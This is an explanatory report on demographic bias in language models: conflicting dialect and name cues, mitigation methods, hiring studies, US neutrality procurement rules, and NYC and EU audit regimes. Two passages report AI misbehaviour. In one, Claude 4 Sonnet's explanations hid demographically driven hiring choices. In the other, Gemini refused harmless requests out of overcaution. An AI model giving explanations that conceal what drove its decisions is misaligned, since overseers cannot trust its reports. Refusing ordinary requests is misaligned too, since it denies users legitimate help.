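*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on why tests disagree. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, asking for advice on health, salaries and legal problems. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, a record of earlier conversations or a direct statement, and gender through all of these except dialect.

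In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects, at least two cues for race gave clearly opposite results, with one indicating an advantage for Black users and another a disadvantage. Cues for gender also conflicted in eight of the nine. Tonneau and colleagues took the direction that most cues supported in each combination as a reference. A test with a single cue would have contradicted it 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority isn't necessarily right.

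One reason the tests disagree is that models don't always pick up the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a direct statement, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list. A name-based test may therefore find no bias because the model hasn't connected the name with a race. In this study too, names usually produced little difference between Black and White users.

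But a cue can also affect the answer without the model guessing the user's race. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. AAVE changes the grammar and reading level of a request, and the model may have reacted to those. The effect on the user is the same either way, but the cause matters to developers because removing names and racial labels would not fix a reaction to grammar.

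### Fair answers to direct questions, unfair reactions to dialect

Covert bias is bias that direct questions about a group don't reveal. The best-known evidence is a 2024 Nature paper by Hofmann and colleagues, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted matched-guise testing, a linguistics method in which people hear the same content in two accents or dialects and judge the speaker. Language models completed sentences such as "A person who says [tweet] is …", with the tweet in either African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Standard American English.

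The models gave fairly positive descriptions of African Americans when a prompt mentioned them openly, but produced more negative traits, such as "lazy", when only the use of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) suggested race. The contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, including GPT-4. That training had apparently changed how the models described Black people when race was mentioned, but not how they described someone who wrote in AAVE.

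Newer models still react to dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using both names and dialect. Every model was more likely to call a person hireable if their name suggested they were Black, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But every model was less likely to call the writer of an introduction hireable if the text was in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), by an average of 30.5 points. The models also rated messages in AAVE as more toxic, by an average of 9.1 points. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that these models slightly favour Black applicants.

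The 30.5-point penalty may not all reflect racial bias. Törnberg used 15 pairs of introductions and added AAVE features systematically, so the dialect may be denser than in most people's writing. A comparison with other informal English would help show how much of the penalty is specific to AAVE. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) cites work finding that models also attribute negative traits to speakers of some German dialects. This suggests that part of the problem is a general preference for standard language, which would still put applicants who write in AAVE at a disadvantage.

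Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence and politeness. The tweets in each pair expressed the same intent, one in AAVE and the other in Standard American English. The models generally gave the AAVE tweets worse ratings, and the gap was usually larger when they rated both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. This matters for recruitment because employers often want applicants compared for a shortlist, not scored separately.

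Naming the dialect in the prompt didn't solve the problem, and in side-by-side comparisons it widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 results, but the earlier test mentioned a group of people, while the newer one labelled a way of writing. A model could describe African Americans favourably and still treat "AAVE" as a label for bad English.

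Dialect can also make a model more willing to answer. Haq and Saldías asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B to complete sentences on sensitive subjects. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the instruction was in AAVE. Their answers to AAVE prompts were more negative in tone, particularly on politics and religion. The AAVE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which is closer to a caricature than to most people's writing. The size of the effect in real conversations is therefore uncertain.

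The newest models in these dialect studies date from 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran tested later models, but only with names, so their results don't show whether those models still penalise dialect.

### What a credible test needs

A good test reproduces the decision the product will make. If a recruiting tool ranks twenty full CVs at a time, the auditor should test it on that task, with the same system prompt and settings as in real use. The CVs should differ in quality, to disguise the test and give the model something to judge. Some should be borderline, since an obvious case can hide bias, as the patients' own ratings did in the pain study.

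The auditor should then signal each group in several of the ways real applicants do, using many names and, where writing style is visible, dialect. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue separately, because an average can hide effects in opposite directions. For the recruiting tool, a 3-point advantage from names and a 30-point penalty from dialect would need different fixes. Testing more than one format is also worthwhile, especially if the employer might later switch from scores to rankings.

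Each result needs a baseline. The auditor can send the same request twice to measure random variation, and add an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, to see how much any change affects the result. Rotating the order of the applications keeps an advantage for the first position from being mistaken for demographic bias. The auditor should also use the same applications for every group, including in any smaller follow-up test.

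An auditor can check whether a test would detect a bias large enough to matter by adding one to a copy of the results. For example, if a five-point gap in shortlisting would be unacceptable, the auditor can lower one group's shortlisting rate by five points and see whether the analysis detects it. If it doesn't, a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence against a gap of that size.

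More prompts won't necessarily help if they repeat the same cases. The 19,800 outputs in the dispatch audit came from 15 pairs of calls, and Tonneau and colleagues built their 14.8 million prompts from 501 questions. Repeating a case measures the model's response to that case more precisely but provides little information about other cases. Young and Matthews had only six cases, so even if all six pointed the same way, their case-level test could not produce a p-value below 0.031, which is not significant after correction for seven comparisons. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually add more cases before more repetitions.

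## Can developers reduce bias without introducing new bias?

A developer whose model fails a bias test can rebalance the training data, add examples of fair behaviour in post-training, tell the model in the prompt to ignore race and gender, hide those details from the model, or edit its internal representation of a group. Each method can shrink the measured disparity, but it can also make the model favour the group it previously disadvantaged, or worsen a disparity that nobody is measuring.

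### Telling the model to ignore race and gender

Instructing a model not to discriminate is the easiest measure to apply, and it works well in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs that differed only in the applicant's apparent race or gender and asked whether to interview each person. They tried four warnings against discrimination, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. Averaged over the four warnings, racial gaps in interview rates were about two percentage points or less.

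The researchers then made the task more realistic by keeping the warnings but adding the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, though the gaps between women and men were usually smaller. They were all about as large after the researchers removed phrases from Meta's description that might have encouraged them, such as "people from all backgrounds".

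When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic cue changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender, so a manager reading them would not have noticed the bias.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also found that none of the prompting strategies it compared consistently stopped a model's existing biases from carrying over into its prompted answers. An employer can still include a warning, but it should test the warning with the company description and selection rule it will actually use.

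### Hiding the details

The developer can also delete names, pronouns and statements of race or gender from a CV before the model receives it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found some support for this when they repeated part of their audit of six small models without the demographic label. They concluded that the label was the main cause of the disparities.

Details in an anonymised CV can still reveal an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised CVs, naming a college's alumni technology network. They assigned some applicants to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others to Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White and of broadly similar standing. The models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college's name can also indicate prestige, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers edited the models' representation of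 race, so race probably explains much of it.

An applicant's dialect is harder to hide than the name of their college because it appears in everything they have written. A developer could have another model rewrite the application in standard English, but the employer would then learn less about how the applicant writes, which matters for some jobs.

### Editing the representation of a group

The edit that Karvonen and Marks used takes four steps:

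1. Run the model on many texts that differ in, say, the person's race, and average its internal activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction *u* that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. While the model reads an application, move every activation *v* to the midpoint:

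v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction. If the averages for the two groups are 1 and 3, then *b* is 2, and an activation at 2.8 moves to 2 along that direction but is otherwise unchanged.

Moving the component along *u* to the midpoint kept the gaps below 2.5 points in the four open models tested, and usually below 1, even when the only cue was a college. The edit worked on real CVs even though the directions came from short synthetic scenarios. It lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Deleting the component instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The method needs access to a model's internals, so a firm that rents a closed model would have to ask the vendor to apply it.

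Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, had much less success. They used StereoSet, a benchmark that offers three continuations of a sentence. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotyped option is that he doesn't speak English, the opposite option is that he went to college and teaches, and the third is an unrelated remark about dogs. The benchmark combines two percentages:

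score = C × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

C is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a relevant continuation as more likely than an unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it rates the stereotype as more likely than its opposite. A model with C at 90 and S at 60 scores 72. It would score 90 if S were 50, which would mean that it favored the stereotype and its opposite equally often.

Chand and colleagues tested four methods of reducing bias on ten models with one to seven billion parameters. One method gives the model an instruction, two edit its activations, and the fourth, BiasEdit, changes some of its weights. Each of the 160 runs targeted one bias, about race, gender, religion or profession. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of runs. The score got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on the other three biases.

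A lower score doesn't always mean more stereotyping, because the score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, as the smaller models tended to. BiasEdit looked best, lowering S for the targeted bias in 72.5% of runs, compared with 35% to 45% for the other methods. But it was trained on StereoSet items, which probably inflated its result, and the count treats any fall in S as a success. A model that went from 55 to 30 would count, even though its new bias against the stereotype would be larger than its original bias toward it.

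The two studies don't really contradict each other. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, moved activations to a midpoint and measured interview decisions instead of sentence preferences. They edited race and gender together and tested only those two, so they would have missed any side effects on bias related to age, religion or disability.

### Changing what the model learns

Rebalancing means adding text about groups underrepresented in the training data, giving such text more weight, or adding copies of sentences with the demographic words swapped. If "the nurse said that she" appears nine times as often as "the nurse said that he", adding swapped copies can make the two phrases equally common. But swapping words without regard to context can produce false sentences, such as ones that describe past popes as women.

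Rebalancing the training data is expensive because the developer has to retrain the model. Chand and colleagues compared only methods that avoid full retraining, so they didn't test it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* reports that removing toxic sentences reduced bias, but that isn't rebalancing, so the case for rebalancing a current assistant's data is mostly indirect.

The evidence for fairness examples in post-training is more direct. *Self-Debias* (2026) trained a model to correct biased steps in its own reasoning, which raised its average benchmark score from 52.3 to 81.5. A model trained only on good answers scored 78.3 when it answered directly but 44.2 when it then had to correct itself. Adding correction examples to the training raised the score after self-correction to 80.9. Asking a model to check its answer for bias can evidently make the answer worse if the model hasn't learned how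 to correct itself.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) uses unlearning to weaken stereotyped associations while preserving their opposites, with safeguards to keep the bias from reversing. The paper reports less bias, no reversal and little loss of general ability. The reduction in bias also transferred between variants of the same model, and the paper presents this as evidence that bias forms in pre-training and persists through later training. A much larger study of hiring, however, seems to trace bias to post-training.

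### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models, 20 post-trained and nine base, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public labour-market data. They made eight versions of each candidate's CV, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled, and stated these attributes near the top. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

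From these choices the researchers estimated how much each characteristic shifted the decision when everything else was equal. They express the result as a log discrimination ratio, the natural logarithm of one group's selection rate divided by the other's. Zero means equal rates. To convert it, raise *e* to that power:

- For women compared with men, the ratio was +0.119. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, models chose women about 13% more often.
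- For Black candidates compared with White ones, it was +0.079, or about 8% more often.
- For disabled candidates compared with others, it was −0.066, or about 6% less often.

These are averages for the 20 post-trained models. In a contest between an otherwise identical man and woman, 13% means the woman would win about 53 times in 100 and the man 47. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but the direction of the disability effect varied.

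The female advantage is worth less than three months of work experience. The study compares it to a year of education, which makes it sound larger because the models gave education little weight and experience much more.

The researchers compared ten post-trained models with their base versions. Post-training increased the female advantage by 396%, the Black advantage by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. It also increased the weights the models gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. The base models had hardly responded to anything in the CVs, and a model that chooses almost at random will show little discrimination.

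Dividing each demographic effect by the weight of a year's experience allows for this:

| Candidates | Base: log ratio | Post-trained: log ratio | Base: equivalent experience | Post-trained: equivalent experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

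On this measure, the first two effects barely changed and the disability penalty shrank. Post-training did amplify the effect of group membership on the models' choices, which is the effect that matters to applicants. But most of that amplification came with a general increase in the CV's influence on those choices. The result is also compatible with the claim that bias forms in pre-training, because it doesn't show that the base models were free of bias.

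The averages also hide differences between CVs. Post-training gave all three groups more credit for the same general skills, but it added a penalty for all three when a CV listed no work experience. The female advantage was larger in better-paid occupations, and the disability penalty was larger where more disabled people work.

In a meta-analysis of experiments that sent fictitious applications to human employers, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive replies, disabled applicants 41% fewer and women 4% more. The sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable with the models', since employers can reject everyone and the models had to pick one of two applicants, but the effect for race clearly runs in the opposite direction.

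### Does the training data explain the disability penalty?

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the post-training data of the Olmo 3 models, the only ones in the study with fully open training data. Of the 110,295 safety examples, 4.6% mention disability, 5.8% mention gender and 5.1% mention race. The difference is larger in examples that argue for a group's equal standing, where disability appears 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

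They also changed one demographic label at a time and measured how the model's activations moved towards or away from choosing that candidate. By the last layer of Olmo 3 32B, post-training had shifted this effect towards choosing women and Black candidates and slightly away from choosing disabled candidates.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by retraining. With only three groups, many other differences between them could produce the same ordering. The groups also don't fully follow the predicted order, because race has more of the equality examples than gender, yet post-training increased the female advantage more across the ten pairs. A direct test would be to add examples about disability to Olmo 3's data, repeat the post-training and see whether the penalty disappears.

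### Why name-based tests found almost nothing

Recent name-based tests by Vohra and Ravikiran and by Young and Matthews found no racial or gender differences that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The most obvious reason these results differ from Wang and colleagues' is that Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's group outright. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment without labels supports this explanation, as does Tonneau and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.2 nearly always identified Black users from a statement but usually failed to do so from a name.

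That can't be the whole explanation, because Karvonen and Marks found large gaps with names once the prompt described a real company. The other differences between the studies remain untested as causes:

- Wang and colleagues forced a choice between two people, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.
- The name-based hiring test used newer models, which may treat applicants more equally.
- A shift from 50 to 52 wins in 100 is small, and a study with fewer decisions could miss it.

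Running the same CVs through the same models, once with names and once with a stated group, would settle much of this, but not the disability result, because a name doesn't indicate disability. For the same reason, an employer that tests its system only with names can't detect the disability penalty.

### Google's false pictures of history

In February 2024, a measure against bias caused plain errors in Google's Gemini assistant. Google had just added a feature that generated pictures of people and had tuned it to show a variety of people. MobileSyrup reports that Gemini then drew racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and included non-White people among the Founding Fathers of the United States.

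Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February, which removed accurate pictures along with false ones. The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, acknowledged in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the images were inaccurate or even offensive. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, he identified two causes: Google's tuning had not allowed for requests where a range of people was clearly wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees he hoped the service would be in better shape when it returned (Allyn, 2024).

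The tuning makes sense for a request such as "a doctor", which leaves race and gender open. It fails when the request or the historical record specifies them. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a context, and describes the opposite error. When asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku defaulted to a woman. Even when the story began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse female. Developers need to test prompts that leave race and gender open as well as prompts where these are already determined, because a change that improves the output for the first kind can make it worse for the second.

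### Three ideas of fairness

Google's error was easy to recognise because the facts were known. With hiring, people disagree about what a fair result would be.

One view is that fairness means identical treatment, so changing only an applicant's group should never change the decision. The counterfactual tests measure this, and by this standard an advantage for Black or female applicants is as much a bias as a penalty. Another view is that fairness depends on outcomes. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the US, a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of another's is initial evidence of adverse impact. All three average disparities in the hiring study would pass this test. The selection rate for men was about 89% of that for women, and the rate for disabled candidates was about 94% of that for others.

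Treating individuals identically can conflict with selecting groups at equal rates. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 40 in the first group and 20 in the second have the required licence. An employer that selects everyone with a licence treats individuals identically, but it selects 40% of the first group and 20% of the second. To equalise the rates, it must reject qualified people from the first group or accept unqualified people from the second. It could also ask why fewer people in the second group have a licence, but changing the model can't close that gap.

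A third view is that fair treatment sometimes requires recognising a difference. Wang and colleagues point out that US law on race and sex centres on equal treatment, while the Americans with Disabilities Act also requires reasonable accommodation. If a candidate has a two-year gap in her CV because of surgery, ignoring her disability means counting the gap against her. A counterfactual test would record an adjustment for the gap as bias, and hiding or editing out her disability would make the adjustment impossible.

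No single setting of a general assistant can satisfy all three views. Removing race and gender from decisions about whom to interview is defensible when they have no bearing on the job. Removing them would be a bad idea in a medical assistant, which may need a patient's sex to interpret a test result. Defining fairness for each use is therefore safer than building one definition into the model.

### US demands for neutral models

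Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order bans manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

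The case for the order is that public money should not pay for distorted answers. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of White people but made them for people of other races. It also says that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models, so it covers only the models that the government buys. Supporters can also point to a Washington Post analysis that the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 summarises in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). On about 29 sensitive issues, GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments almost every time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time and gave both sides 47% of the time, but never gave only a right-leaning view. These results depend heavily on which issues the testers choose and what they count as left-leaning.

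The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts and collect basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, filter settings and the results of bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules exempt national security systems but encourage agencies to apply the principles there too.

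Companies objected that nobody could guarantee compliance. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a contractors' coalition said its members could not promise neutrality in models they do not control. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts.

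The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, largely conceded this point. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

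Critics welcomed the change but objected to some of the wording. Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says officials could still use the clause to pressure vendors, though he thinks the shorter version leaves less room for this. A developer could face the same problem with its own fairness measures. Officials might disagree, for example, about whether an instruction to avoid stereotypes is a safeguard for accuracy or ideology.

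The order itself remains in force. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon told its purchasing staff that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language they can adapt to each purchase. GSA still plans formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. The budget office's rules expire on 11 December 2027 unless its director extends them.

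## What can a required audit show about a deployed system?

A company can test its own system for bias and keep the results private. Some laws therefore require companies to have their systems audited and to publish at least part of the audit. What an audit can show depends on who chose the question and what the auditor could examine.

| Type | Who chooses the question | Access | Who sees the result |
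|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The company | Anything the company holds | The company, unless it publishes |
| Commissioned audit | The company and its auditor, within any legal rules | What the company provides or the law guarantees | The company, plus the public if the law or the company provides for it |
| Outside audit | Researchers or journalists | Usually only what any user can see | Everyone, once they publish |
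| Regulator's inspection | The regulator, within its powers | Documents and systems it can demand | The regulator, and often the public only through its decision |

Laws often call commissioned audits "independent," which can mislead. New York City's hiring law bars an independent auditor from working for the employer or the vendor or having a financial stake in either, but one of them still picks the auditor. xAI did not pick the Reuters reporters who tested Grok, but those reporters could see only Grok's answers, while the European Commission could order X to preserve its internal documents.

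### The impact ratio in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

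The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the figure at the centre of every audit:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

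The ratio compares outcomes for real applicants, so it can't show why they differ. A tool that treated everyone identically could produce 0.75 if a smaller share of women than men were qualified, and a tool that marked women down could produce 1.00 if a larger share of women were qualified. A counterfactual test could distinguish these cases, but the law doesn't require one.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of them are men, women are one ninth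 as likely as men to get an interview.

### No pass mark

Neither the law, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, nor the city's rules set an acceptable ratio. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not take any specific action after a bad result. One worked example in the rules includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that published this figure and kept using the tool would comply with Local Law 144, though it might be breaking separate laws against discrimination.

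The penalties are for using a tool without an audit, publication or notice. A first violation costs at most $500 and each later one $500 to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Thirty days without an audit would therefore cost at most $44,000 for that breach alone, which a large employer could easily afford.

People often compare the published ratios with the US four-fifths rule, and the 0.75 in the example would fall below its 0.8 threshold. But this is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination, and it ignores sample size. Selection rates of 40% for men and 30% for women give a ratio of 0.75 however many people apply. If 20 men and 20 women apply, eight men and six women are selected, a difference that could easily be chance. If 2,000 of each apply, 800 men and 600 women are selected, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

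The rule may soon lose its official standing because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind part of the federal guidelines it comes from. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The Justice Department has also concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on unequal outcomes are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the federal statute on unequal outcomes. The city would still require the ratio, but readers of an audit would have no official standard for judging it.

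Another federal change affects the city's law more directly, because the city defines its categories of race and sex as those that employers must report to the EEOC. In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end that reporting, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (Hsu, 2026). Unless the city writes its own list, its definition will refer to a requirement that no longer exists.

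### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

That gap doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law. Not all such software scores people, and the city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

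In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios were for race, alone or combined with sex. This is weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds, because a full audit can report 23 ratios, some for very small groups, so one low ratio will often be due to chance. In the city's example, three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, which gave a ratio of 0.33. If one more had done so, the ratio would have been 0.44.

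Missing data makes even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law leaves those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

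Suppose a tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the most selected group's rate was 50%. The published ratio would be 0.80. If there were also 50 applicants whose group was unknown, the group's rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, in which every unknown applicant belongs to the group in question. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

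The data may also have little to do with the employer that posts the audit. Auditors may pool records from several employers and different kinds of job. When there are too few records, they may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. The city sets no standard for test data. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit provided no information about the tool.

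An auditor can do more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes criteria for this law that add governance and risk assessment to the ratios. But Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the system, or whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process around it.

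### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. Comptroller staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.)

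DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. One company may account for several of them.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because most of the test complaints were misrouted and applicants may never learn that a tool rejected them. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations beyond those people complain about, or to study why so few people complain.

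That may be changing under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new data analysis division. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

### Groups and uses the law misses

Local Law 144 requires results only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can comply without examining disability, age or pregnancy. Such an audit would not show the disability penalty that Wang, Shen and Thaler found in language models' hiring decisions, and it would show a dialect penalty only through its effect on the racial ratios. The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

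The law also misses many of the ways an employer can use a general chatbot:

- A recruiter asks it to search a CV database for people worth inviting. They haven't applied yet, so the law doesn't cover them.
- A manager asks it to rate applicants but gives the rating no more weight than the interview.
- It writes a job advertisement whose wording puts some groups off.
- It helps decide who gets a pay rise or loses their job, since the law covers only hiring and promotion.

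A prose summary of a CV is harder to classify. The law applies to "simplified output", such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation, and a summary that emphasizes one applicant's weaknesses may not count. If the manager then asks the model which applicant is best and follows its answer, the law should apply, but the employer may not know about the exchange.

### Audits and bias duties in the European Union

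The EU's Digital Services Act requires a broader audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once a year, each company must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties under the Act. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the overall opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why not. The company must later publish the report but may remove confidential material.

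One of those duties is to assess and reduce systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The Act does not prescribe a metric like the impact ratio, so the auditor has to judge whether the company's assessment was diligent. The duty can cover a generative feature if it is part of a designated platform. It covers a standalone chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot.

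A generative feature can escape scrutiny even when yearly audits are required. Vergnolle found that X's risk reports omitted Grok, which the audit requirement evidently did not prevent.

The EU's AI Act sets more specific duties on bias for "high-risk" systems, which include those used to recruit staff or judge creditworthiness. The provider must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. For recruitment systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance, although regulators can demand the documents. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can become the provider and take on these duties.

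The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check the amended text of the Act before relying on these dates.

None of these regimes measures homogenization. Each examines one company or one system at a time, and a tool could have perfect impact ratios while rejecting the same people at every employer that uses it. New York's auditors sometimes hold pooled records from several employers. If those records identified individuals, the auditors could count how many applicants the same tool rejected more than once, but the law doesn't require them to.

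### Why results expire

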